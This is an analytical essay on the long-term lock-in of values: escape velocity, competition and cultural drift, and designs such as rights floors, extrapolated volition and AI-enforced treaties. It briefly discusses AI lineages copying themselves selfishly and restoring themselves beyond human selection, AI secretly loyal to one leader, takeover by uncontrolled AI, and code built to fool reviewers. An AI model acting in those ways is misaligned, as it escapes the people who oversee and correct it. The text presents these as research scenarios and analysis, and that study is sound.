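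Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a more general argument that some features of society will eventually settle. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. At 0.1% a year, the probability is about 63% after a thousand years and more than 99.99% after ten thousand. The yearly chance could change, for example if people learned to avoid such states. But the three reply that if stable states that are fairly likely today became permanently very unlikely, something about society must already have stabilised.

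### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could secure its rule for a million years in stages, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". He describes a world government whose leaders can at first count on only ten more years in power. They use those ten years to make another twenty very likely, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on.

To see how much the doubling matters, suppose the leaders have a 5% chance (an invented figure) of losing power in each period. If every period lasts ten years, they will probably fall within 140 years. If each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover about 1.3 million years, and the chance of surviving all of them is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. The leaders would still fall eventually, because they face the same risk in every new period. But if that risk also halved each time, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, they would have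 about a 90% chance of never losing power.

Escape velocity is also demanding. In these figures, the seventeenth period lasts 655,360 years, so keeping the risk over the whole period to 5% requires an annual risk of about one in 13 million. No regime could achieve that just by carrying on as before. Nothing guarantees that the periods will get longer, either. If ten secure years made only eight more possible, and each later period was also a fifth shorter than the last, the total would never exceed 50 years. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on technology that makes each extension easier than the one before.

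Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had earlier described a similar process, in which an institution at first expects to last a few decades and later a few hundred years. They argue that this is easier than immediate lock-in because the institution can spread out the cost, learn to build more stable AI systems as it goes, and put off deciding which values to preserve.

The events that determine which values are locked in could happen before the technology that makes lock-in possible exists. MacAskill suggests that the American founding may be an example. The founders' constitution has helped liberal values survive in a recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States is first to build superintelligent AI, and then creates AI-enforced institutions based on those values, the founders will have influenced the very long-term future.

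### Which kinds of value have an advantage

None of these writers ranks values by how likely they are to be locked in, but the mechanisms they describe would make some values easier to lock in than others.

The plainest advantage goes to the values of *whoever has power early*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a toy model of how a small lead could grow. Suppose that every economy grows along the curve e^(t²), which gets steeper much faster than ordinary exponential growth, and that one group is a single unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is then larger than the follower's by a factor of

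e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1),

which is about 20 when *t* is 1 and about 150 when *t* is 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same.

Early power does not always preserve the values of those who had it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that Russia's territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and that the modern Russian state is still powerful largely because of that expansion. Yet communists, who rejected nearly everything the tsars stood for, ruled most of that territory for about seventy years. An early lead can lock in values only if there is also some way of passing them on. A race for that lead does not favour good values either, because the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety may be the fastest.

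Some values require their holders to protect them. MacAskill's example is someone who wants to obey a religious teacher and also wants to keep wanting this. Such a person would refuse any modification that might weaken their obedience, and might avoid conversations that could weaken it. This protection can fail if people can see alternatives. The Soviet Communist Party purged and censored its critics, but Caplan, cited by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, says party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

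The advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because far-sighted people have a reason to protect almost any goal they hold. A liberal who leaves room for a future fascist takeover, for example, puts liberal values at risk. Still, this feature probably favours bad values overall, because good values can survive open argument more easily and so gain less from avoiding it.

People who *want ever more resources and do not discount the future* have a stronger motive for lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a very rich society could easily afford stability, which should appeal to people who gain little from additional wealth. But people who always want more, and who care about the distant future as much as the present, would consider long-term stability essential, because for them nearly everything at stake lies in how civilisation uses the resources of space.

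Economic theory suggests that patient people may also end up with more to spend. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved Frank Ramsey's conjecture that in an economy with a fixed number of households that cannot borrow, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. Small differences in spending can produce large gaps in wealth. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows at 5% a year while the other grows at 4% because its owners spend slightly more, the first family will be about 120 times as rich as the second after 500 years.

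The result does not hold in every economy. Bouché and Pakhnin found in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that if new people keep entering the economy without any inheritance, less patient people can hold on to some of the capital indefinitely. Taxes could also stop the most patient from acquiring everything. Extending the result from patient households to patient values is an inference, and it gives little indication of whether those values are good. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with flourishing lives has as much reason to save as someone who wants to fill it with temples. People who accept the total view in population ethics may find the advantage of patience mildly encouraging, because on their view more wellbeing is always better and the future is not discounted.

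*Certainty* helps values get locked in because people without doubts see no reason to wait. This too is an inference, though it fits MacAskill's example of the zealot who gives up the ability to doubt. But uncertain people might also seek stability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine a group that has little idea what the long-term future should look like but wants to guarantee good conditions for future people to work it out. Such a group might fix its values only after centuries of reflection, if at all. If certainty is an advantage, it therefore mostly favours bad values, because rash people can act before careful ones do. It can also favour good values, since most people are certain, with good reason, that slavery is wrong.

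Values that are easy to state and verify should be easier to lock in by treaty, although none of these authors makes this claim. Countries that distrust each other can rely only on promises they can check, and an inspector can count missiles more easily than judge whether a government respects human dignity. This advantage would be much smaller within a single institution, because an AGI could store and apply nuanced values. Simplicity also doesn't protect a value from outside pressure. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Some simple rules are very valuable, such as a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, but negotiators who include only what they can verify may leave out much of what makes life good.

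Finally, values that *many parties can accept as a compromise* could attract enough support to become permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems to represent all their interests, then give those systems the military power to enforce the agreement. Without such enforcement, each side has to worry that the other will break its word once it becomes stronger. This mechanism only works while several parties have power, because a dominant country would not need to compromise. It seems more favourable to good values than the other mechanisms, since each party can veto whatever it finds most appalling. But a compromise protects only those who take part in it, so if every negotiator was content with factory farming, the agreement would probably preserve it.

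### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so this is an estimate of how much of the present uncertainty will be gone by 2100. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds today. The variance would fall by a third if events this century left a well-informed observer either 79% or 21% confident of the excellent outcome. It would also fall by a third, on average, if there were a one-in-three chance that events this century settled the outcome and they otherwise changed nothing.

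MacAskill reached this figure by judgement, without a model. He thinks AGI will probably arrive this century and that explosive technological and industrial growth will more likely than not follow. He expects this growth to make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, and its leaders to secure their position at least temporarily. Longer lives and the settlement of space would then help make that position permanent. The step from temporary to permanent power seems the weakest, because it relies on escape velocity, which no regime has yet achieved.

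Forecasts for the first step have changed a lot since he wrote. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the essay, he gave a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid AI-driven progress in AI) would start within ten years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would be very close to AGI, though it might still cost more than a human.

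The main evidence for the new forecast comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model from Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. They are not sure why the model was wrong, so their new dates could also be quite inaccurate.

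Earlier AGI should not raise MacAskill's estimate by much. The forecast he relied on already gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2100. Even if the whole reduction in variance depended on AGI, raising that chance to 100% would increase his estimate only from 33% to 37%. The larger effect is that governments would have less time to prepare. They may have only a few years to decide how to handle AI-enforced constitutions, treaties between AI-armed powers, and claims to other stars.

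## The case that competition will decide which values last

Most routes to lock-in described so far begin with a choice, such as a ruler writing a constitution or parents designing their children. But some of the largest changes in history happened without anyone choosing them, and the long-run future may turn out the same way.

Assadi's main example is the spread of farming. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Because early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, the writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. A band could refuse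 to farm, but it could not stop its neighbours from farming and eventually outnumbering it.

This account is plausible but not certain. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi points out that no early farmers left memoirs explaining their reasons, and he allows that farming may have been the better life. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that a process nobody controls can change how almost everyone lives.

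Whether a future counts as "evolutionary" in his sense depends on what the most powerful people or groups wanted before the competition began. Their descendants may be content with the result, since people who are well adapted to a way of life often like it. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied doesn't count, because the parties would have agreed to it. Markets or elections that a society sets up on purpose don't count either.

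### Two routes to a future nobody chose

Competition could settle into a lasting equilibrium. The industrial revolution changed which practices gave an advantage, so farming societies did not stay dominant in their original form. If invention eventually stops, there will be no more such revolutions, and the practices that win at the final level of technology could stay dominant indefinitely.

This can be hard to believe today, because rich countries do many things that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, Assadi notes that many of them restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could make their economies more competitive. He gives two reasons to think they may not always be free to make such choices. First, technology now changes so fast that no set of institutions has time to spread across the world before conditions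 change again. If progress slowed, selection would have time to work. Second, people live far above subsistence because economies have been growing faster than populations. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, that growth must end, and population could then catch up. Hanson calls the present a "dream time", in which people can have beliefs and habits that do nothing to help them survive.

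The argument is weakest in assuming that population would catch up, since people in rich countries now have few children. Assadi considers the question open for humans but thinks the argument is stronger for digital minds, because software is easy to copy and a population explosion would not require most people to want one.

Competition could also change what people want. If digital minds do most of the work, employers will make more copies of the ones that work best, and these may be the ones that most enjoy their work or most fear doing it badly. After many rounds of copying, most minds might have goals that nobody at the start would have chosen. A race to settle space could have a similar effect, because groups that spent resources on anything except expansion might fall behind. These changes would be hard to reverse, because even if a civilisation later gained the power to stop competing,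 it would choose its future using values that competition had already shaped.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined an extreme version in which uploaded minds hand over one mental task after another to more efficient specialised software. If these minds outcompete minds that do their own thinking, there may eventually be no one left who has any experiences, even as the economy produces ever more sophisticated technology. Bostrom also worried that art, play and humour could disappear. They may have evolved partly because they advertise a person's abilities, which would be unnecessary among minds that could inspect one another directly.

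These scenarios are possibilities. Selection could remove consciousness only if a system can do competitive work without it, and that premise is disputed. Assadi understands Hanson to think that a great many kinds of system are conscious. If that is right, there is much less reason to fear that consciousness will be lost.

### Selection among AI systems

Selection may soon begin to act on AI systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers the prospect that AI systems will design their own successors. The traits of future systems would then depend partly on which earlier systems were best at designing and spreading descendants. At first, people would still decide which systems received computing power, and therefore which lineages grew.

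While people have that control, competition might favour systems that help them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that can either serve people or put all their resources into copying themselves. Serving people leaves fewer resources for copying, and if all AI lineages share the benefits of a thriving human population, a helpful lineage gains no advantage over a selfish one. But copies of one system often share the same weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit them all. If people then restore the copies that served them well, being helpful improves a lineage's chance of surviving such a failure.

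An example with invented figures shows how this could be an advantage. In four years out of five, selfish copies triple in number and helpful copies double. In the fifth year, a failure destroys 99% of the selfish copies, but people restore all the helpful ones. Over the five years, a purely selfish lineage shrinks to 81% of its original size (3⁴ × 0.01), while a purely helpful one grows 16-fold. A lineage whose copies always split evenly between the two does best and grows about 20-fold (2.5⁴ × 0.505). If people instead cannot tell which copies were helpful and restore half of each kind, the selfish lineage grows about 40-fold and the helpful one only 8-fold.

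Lo and Zhao describe several ways helpful AI systems could lose their advantage even if people can identify them. AI systems might learn to restore themselves, or become so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. People might also stop checking which systems are helpful, because whoever checks does the work while everyone benefits. Even if selection preserves some helpfulness, it may not be enough for humans to survive.

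Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is less worried. He argues that living things evolved to keep themselves alive, whereas language models produce outputs for people and take their goals from users' prompts, so they have no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources. This may be right about today's systems, but selection does not require such a drive. In Lo and Zhao's model, systems become more common simply by being copied more.

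### Three ways out

The spread of farming does not show that competition must decide the outcome again. Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across continents, so they could not have chosen between farming and foraging even if they had all agreed. Assadi accepts that this limits what we can infer from history, because technology may remove the obstacles that kept earlier people from choosing. He describes three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future, though none is certain to.

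A *world government* could ban practices that give their users an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. For example, it could limit the copying of digital minds, or assign property in space so that the fastest settlers did not get everything. There has never been a world government, though political units have grown from small bands to countries of over a billion people, which might suggest that one comes next. It could form by consent or by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump could take China or the United States from about 15% to 95%. A world government would have to last, since competition could resume if it broke up, even after a million years.

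*Strong coordination* could achieve the same thing without a single ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were in danger of overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered locations, drew lots for them, and moved to the next location each day. Anyone who cheated would be in someone else's spot, so the fishers could enforce the rules themselves. Countries have also had some success at coordinating, most notably in phasing out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

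Rivals with more at stake find it harder to trust each other. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by dividing the disputed territory 60–40, but the weaker country would fear that the stronger one would use its gains to demand more. An AI-enforced treaty could remove that fear, but only if each side were sure the other had not sabotaged the design.

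The Underhanded C Contest shows how difficult that could be. Entrants write code that looks harmless to expert judges but secretly misbehaves. In 2015, the task was to write a program for checking that a country was really dismantling nuclear warheads. A cheating country could make the winning program accept objects that contained very little nuclear material, and so keep more weapons than it admitted. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check what a program does, might have caught the trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what the proof had established.

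People with a *strong defensive advantage* would not need to coordinate, because they could ignore their competitors and remain safe. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islanders, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance might protect groups in space in the same way.

Safety from attack may not be enough to stop competition from deciding which values last. If whoever reaches a star first can keep it forever, the groups that care most about expansion could end up with most of the stars without violence. The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that people with other goals could expand as fast as everyone else, then use their territory as they liked once no one could take it from them. That would work only if their values did not slow their expansion.

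### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi argues that if all three conditions are absent, nothing will stop competition from determining the future. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Their product is 0.18, so someone who accepts them should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 18%. Assadi adds that human extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI could come first. If the chance of that were 25%, the lower bound would fall to 13.5%.

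His paper aims to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the possibility, without endorsing particular figures. If all three factors are equal, each must be below about 0.215 for the bound to fall under 1%, so a person would have to be at least 78% sure at each step that the safeguard will appear. That confidence is harder to justify for the second and third factors because they are conditional. The person must be 78% sure that countries will coordinate even in a world where they never managed to form a government. If the same distrust would prevent both, the second factor in the first example might be 0.9 instead of 0.6, and the bound would rise from 18% to 27%.

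When pressed for a number in the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi put his own lower bound at "something like one tenth", but said he had no strong view. The true probability could be much higher. For example, a world government might form and then fail to control competition among its own factions.

The bound could also be too high, because it assumes that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. Competition might also happen to lead somewhere that people would have chosen anyway. Assadi says in the interview that he cares mainly about whether people had a real choice. This avoids the problem, but it means that some evolutionary futures would give nobody reason for regret.

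Selection might also be too weak to determine the result. It works by replacing some competitors with others, so it needs many of them and a fair rate of failure. Three enormous powers, for example, might neither trust one another nor have any great defensive advantage, yet survive for ages because each is too large to collapse easily. Luck and their leaders' decisions could then matter more than the fitness of their values. The product is therefore best read as a lower bound for people who think uncontrolled competition would be strong enough to outweigh these factors.

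### Hanson on takeover, selection and drift

Hanson's Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book separated takeover by a single power from selection among many competitors. If a takeover is coming, it matters a great deal who wins, but if selection is strong enough, the same values might prevail whoever starts out ahead.

Hanson thinks a takeover is less likely than MacAskill does. He argues that only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to producing a takeover, the one in which an AI system very quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he has long been sceptical of such scenarios. He also argues that immortality would not end competition, since bacteria compete even though people thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal.

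He has since argued that selection among human cultures has become dangerously weak. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, from April 2024, he gives three causes of cultural change. First, people may be following an evolved programme, such as behaving differently in crowded places. Second, some cultures may replace others because they work better. Third, he calls everything else drift, and he sees no particular reason to expect drift to help a culture survive.

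Three hundred years ago, according to Hanson's *Our Big Oops*, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. They changed slowly, and when one of them went wrong, war, famine or disease soon let its neighbours replace it. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture that elites share worldwide. Because of wealth and peace, cultures rarely die. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for large changes in values. So cultures now change much more, but they vary less, and selection to correct their mistakes is much weaker.

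Hanson's argument concerns norms that people find hard to break on their own, such as those about family, work and religion. It does not apply to technology or business methods, which individuals and firms can easily vary and test. He compares civilisations to companies. Managers have far more power over a company's culture than anyone has over a civilisation's, because they can fire almost anyone, and they stand to make a fortune if they fix a bad culture. Yet they usually fail, and most innovation in an industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones.

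Hanson's clearest evidence is low fertility. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* puts the end of innovation about 50 to 100 years from now. Insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews), would eventually take over. A group of 400,000 people that doubles every twenty years would reach eight billion in just under 290 years. Hanson then expects the winners to become rich and peaceful, and their values to start drifting too. Competition would keep removing values that had drifted too far, but no set of values would stay dominant, so this would not be lock-in.

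The forecast assumes that these groups will keep growing at the same rate for centuries. Assadi doubts this and recommends a demography paper, *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, which disputes that high-fertility groups must eventually make the population grow. Something else could also intervene during those centuries. Hanson himself says that AI of human ability could strengthen selection if AI systems were free to develop their own cultures.

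*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a more basic objection. If the Amish replace today's liberal culture, selection is working as it should, so it is unclear why this is a problem for humanity and not only for liberals. Hanson replies that anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs a culture that survives. That gives liberals a good reason to worry about low birth rates, but it does not show that the surviving values would be good. The harsh conditions that once disciplined peasant cultures did little to select for kindness.

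### How bad an unchosen future would be

An evolutionary future is not bad by definition. But it would count as value erosion, a term coined by the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe, if it permanently fell far short of the best possible future, even if it were still better than nothing.

Assadi argues that competition might erode good values, because being good at competing and being morally good are different properties, and it would be a strange coincidence if they always went together. If the best futures are also vastly better than merely good ones, then even a fairly pleasant evolutionary future could lose most of the available value. People who think a comfortable, peaceful world is already close to the best possible therefore have much less reason to fear value erosion than people who accept the total view in population ethics.

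Hanson is optimistic about how pleasant such a future would be, the blogger Scott Alexander is very pessimistic, and Assadi guesses it would be "probably better than nothing". Assadi suggests looking at the history of life, which evolution shaped without anyone's guidance. People who think that animals have experienced more happiness than suffering should be more hopeful than those who think the reverse.

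The answer also depends on what makes a life go well. If a good life means getting what one wants, there is some cause for optimism, because evolved creatures tend to want things their environment provides, though many of their desires go unmet. If a good life requires particular things, such as art or friendship, competition could eliminate them without anyone missing them. Even a return to subsistence need not mean misery. In economic history, subsistence can mean just the point at which a population stops growing, and people at that point could in principle be happy.

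Trying to prevent value erosion has its own risks, since a world government strong enough to restrain competition could become a tyranny. It may also be futile. People who expect value erosion because they think leaders have little control over history should doubt that leaders can prevent it. Assadi is more hopeful about helping countries make agreements they can trust, for example by having each side deposit money it would lose if it broke its word. Such agreements would also make war less likely, so they would be useful even if competition were less powerful than he fears.

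## The case for a good lock-in

Competition could erode good values, and a ruler with loyal AI systems could abolish them. Either result might last for millions of years, so people who favour a good lock-in think it would be safer to secure good values first.

### The danger of leaving the future open

A society that locks nothing in risks permanent tyranny, which would only have to take hold once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that many groups would agree that some catastrophes must never happen, such as the use of a weapon that could destroy civilisation. They suggest that preventing anyone from locking in bad, inflexible values could be just as important. They also cite a footnote in *The precipice* where Ord proposes locking in the minimisation of lock-in.

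Suppose, for illustration, that in each century an open society has a 2% chance of falling permanently under bad values and a 1% chance of settling permanently on good ones. It has an even chance of still being open after about 2,300 years, but a two-in-three chance of eventually ending up with bad values. Halving both risks would roughly double the time the society stayed open, but bad values would still be twice as likely as good ones in the end. Even a reckless attempt to fix good values now, with a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of disaster, would be better than waiting. Waiting makes sense only if people use the time to improve the odds, for instance by learning which values are good or by making tyranny harder to establish.

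AI may make liberal institutions in particular less likely to survive. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that even democracies could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need people. The AI systems that replace workers and soldiers might be loyal to a single leader, perhaps secretly. He also thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history were rerun. If so, we can't count on democracy to return after a collapse.

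The argument's weakness is that anyone can use it. MacAskill writes that failing to lock in one's values might seem "morally reckless" to someone who fears a future fascist regime, but a fascist who fears liberal democracy could reason the same way. If every group accepts the argument, each has a reason to act before the others.

One response is to look for a design that people would be willing to let their enemies build. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would not want them to write their own moral principles into it, so he concludes that he should not write in his either. This reasoning rules out locking in a complete vision of the good life. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also calls that a great mistake, because we know so little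 about what the best futures would look like. The remaining options lock in something more limited.

### A society that is wrong about digital minds

A good design should let later generations correct their founders' mistakes. For example, a society might lock in its rules believing that software cannot feel anything, when in fact many of its AI systems can suffer. Its citizens would own these systems and copy or delete them as they please.

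This mistake could affect almost everyone who ever lives because, as MacAskill points out, digital minds can multiply faster than humans, use less energy and live in far more places. He also expects people to take the rights of digital minds too lightly. These minds might not protest, since companies that profit from owning AI systems have a reason to train them not to ask for rights. MacAskill does not claim to know what rights they should have, and he warns that giving them too many too early could increase the risk that humans lose control.

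### A floor of rights and prohibitions

The most modest design guarantees a few basic protections and leaves the rest to later generations. These protections might include freedom from torture, freedom of speech, and a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. AI systems that control the police and the army would enforce them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an AI system guarding against weapons of mass destruction can judge some borderline cases differently from its designers, as long as it stops the flagrant ones and rarely interferes with ordinary life.

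The obvious risk is that the founders choose the wrong rules. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also objects that any short list of principles leaves out most of what people care about. In the story *With Folded Hands*, for example, robots protect people from every harm but take away their liberty.

The second objection is much stronger against a list of everything an AI should pursue than against a floor. The robots in the story are dangerous because they run people's lives according to the list. If AI systems only enforced a few limits, people could go on pursuing whatever the list left out. The first objection still stands, because later generations could not remove a rule that turned out to be harmful.

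In the digital-minds case, the floor's wording matters a great deal. If it protects "every human being" and doesn't mention software, a later parliament can pass laws to protect digital minds as well. But if it also guarantees that no government may take away a citizen's property, freeing digital minds owned by citizens would violate the floor. The founders would then have made their mistake permanent without ever discussing it.

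The founders could reduce this danger by letting later generations add to the list of protected beings but never remove anyone from it. Humans would keep their protection, but nobody could undo a mistaken addition. If a parliament granted a right to exist to software that turned out to feel nothing, anyone could make billions of copies and oblige everyone else to keep them running.

### A fixed procedure

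A society could instead choose procedural lock-in, in which only an approved process, such as voting or moral reflection, could change its rules. AI systems would prevent coups and rigged vote counts and carry out whatever the voters decided.

The main attraction of locking in a way of thinking about morality, rather than a particular moral view, is that the founders need to get less right. MacAskill argues that a somewhat mistaken way of thinking may correct itself, whereas a somewhat mistaken moral view is more likely to preserve itself. He is discussing what to build into AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to a constitution.

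But procedures can also be bad and hard to replace. Most democracies ask voters to choose one candidate from a short list, which reveals very little about what they want. Researchers have known of better methods for decades, such as approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. MacAskill knows of no major institution that has made much use of this research, and he thinks this is because new voting rules change who has power. A poor method adopted early could therefore last a very long time. He suggests that AI could help by running realistic simulations of rival methods before anyone sets up a new institution.

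A majority might also vote to abolish the procedure, for example by making one family rulers forever. If the AI guards obey, the procedure has produced a tyranny. If they refuse, the design limits what voters may decide after all. A sensible version probably needs such a limit, at least to protect future elections.

This design lets the society correct its mistake about digital minds as soon as enough voters recognize it. They may be slow to do so, since they benefit from owning the digital minds, who cannot vote and may have learned to say they are content. MacAskill recommends that major new laws expire unless legislators renew them, and he thinks this would be especially useful for the rights of AI systems. People would then have to reconsider the question, though they could give the same wrong answer each time.

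The correction could endanger humans if it gave digital minds the vote. Suppose, for illustration, that ten billion humans live alongside ten million digital minds, whose number doubles every year. If each mind has one vote, humans lose their majority within ten years and hold less than 1% of the votes after 17. A company that could copy its own AI systems could create a majority even sooner. Society could protect digital minds from cruelty without letting them vote, or cap their combined share of the votes. Either measure would make humans safer but leave the digital minds dependent on the goodwill of their former owners.

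### Coherent extrapolated volition

Votes reflect what people want now, including things they want only because they are mistaken. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should instead work out what humanity would want if people were better informed and wiser. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Although Fred decides to take box A, his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense of the word, is to have box B.

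Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to everyone alive. The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together. It would then look for wishes that many people strongly shared and few strongly opposed. A firm wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60%, so the result could differ from a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

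Yudkowsky soon came to doubt that rules requiring broad agreement belonged in the starting design, because they could make that design too hard to replace. He wanted to specify only an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for working out what humanity would like to have next. This might be a constitution, a legislature, a different AI or none at all.

The programmers could turn the AI off but could not steer it towards results they liked. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would have to stop and fail visibly. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

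According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the two main problems with CEV are that it would be extremely difficult to build and that human values might not converge. On the first, the article quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the task is "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", but he was talking about writing CEV as an ordinary computer program. He planned to teach the task to an AI that already had general intelligence. The programmers would still need some way to check that the AI had learned the right task.

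On the second problem, Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and thinks the project should fail if so. He hopes for better because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, and because the hatreds of hostile groups tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. He also believes that most people want to be better, but admits that he has only intuition to support this, and calls it "worthless reasoning".

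In his own worst case, only 20% of people would care about fairness even after the AI had extrapolated their wishes. The other 80% might support a rule letting anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating and torturing innocent digital minds. Selfish people would have no reason to oppose the rule, because it would not hurt anyone whose wishes the AI had consulted.

Yudkowsky considers this a real possibility but refuses to prevent it with a bill of rights. He thinks programmers who wrote in their own moral convictions would be taking over the world, just as the al-Qaeda programmers would if they wrote in theirs. He guesses that humanity would choose to add a bill of rights in the next round. His position is consistent, but the potential victims would have to accept a terrible risk so that the programmers can be fair to everyone else.

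Whether CEV would correct the society's mistake depends on why people mistreat digital minds. If they don't realise that the minds can suffer, better information should change what they want. If they still wouldn't care once they knew, the AI might carry out their wishes. The first round would consult only humans, who could later decide to include others, as in Yudkowsky's example of giving chimpanzees citizenship.

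The method also has a more technical problem with digital minds. To predict people accurately, the AI might need to simulate them in such detail that the simulations became conscious. Yudkowsky would rather avoid this, but he worries that restricting the AI to simpler models could bias its predictions about difficult moral questions. One of his examples is which simulations are conscious, a question close to the one this society got wrong.

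The Last Judge could also prevent the correction. Yudkowsky points out that an American from 1800 would be horrified by much of American life in 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Similarly, a judge who had always thought of digital minds as tools might reject a future in which they were free. But without a judge, no human could stop a disastrous outcome before the AI acted.

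### A treaty enforced by jointly built AI

A treaty needs only what people can agree on now, whereas CEV relies on what they would agree on if they were wiser. Groups with different values could, without accepting one another's morality, divide up resources, limit what each may do, and have a jointly built AI enforce the bargain.

Many groups would have good reason to sign. MacAskill argues that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. This is true for anyone who benefits less from each additional slice. If the value of a share rises with its square root, for example, the guaranteed share is worth 89% as much as the whole pie, and the gamble is worth 80% as much. People who always value twice the resources twice as much would find the two options equally good, so they would need another reason to sign, such as avoiding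 the damage of a war.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues for making some of these deals early. The start of an intelligence explosion may be the last time nobody knows who will come out ahead. While everyone is uncertain, they can agree on terms that benefit them all, but once one side knows it is winning, it can demand more. In a comment on the EA Forum version, one reader suggests that the most valuable early deal would be for the United States and China to build a joint "consensus" AI. As safeguards, the essay recommends requiring the parties to show that they understand the deal, capping how much of the future they can stake, and allowing deals to be cancelled if they were clearly misconceived from the start.

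A treaty could fail because one side sabotaged the shared AI, or because negotiations broke down. If each side's AI can bind itself to a demand, the two may commit to incompatible demands and then fight. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, studies changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. Two countries might agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept the result. Both would avoid the damage of a real war, and neither would gain bargaining power. However, DiGiovanni warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might make commitments that rule out such arrangements.

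Of the four designs, a treaty would probably make the mistake about digital minds hardest to correct. The best time to negotiate a treaty is when nobody knows much about the future, but that is also when people know least about digital minds, and none of the parties represents them. If one country later discovers that digital minds can suffer, it may be able to free those in its own territory, but it cannot change the treaty without the consent of other parties, who may profit from owning them.

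The safeguards would help only a little. A cap would leave some resources uncommitted, which people could use to help digital minds or to rearm. If experts disagreed about digital minds when the parties signed, the deal was not *clearly* misconceived at the time, so the right to cancel misconceived deals might not apply. A broader right would cover the mistake, but any country that regretted the treaty could then claim to have been mistaken, so the others could no longer rely on it.

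### Who interprets the rules

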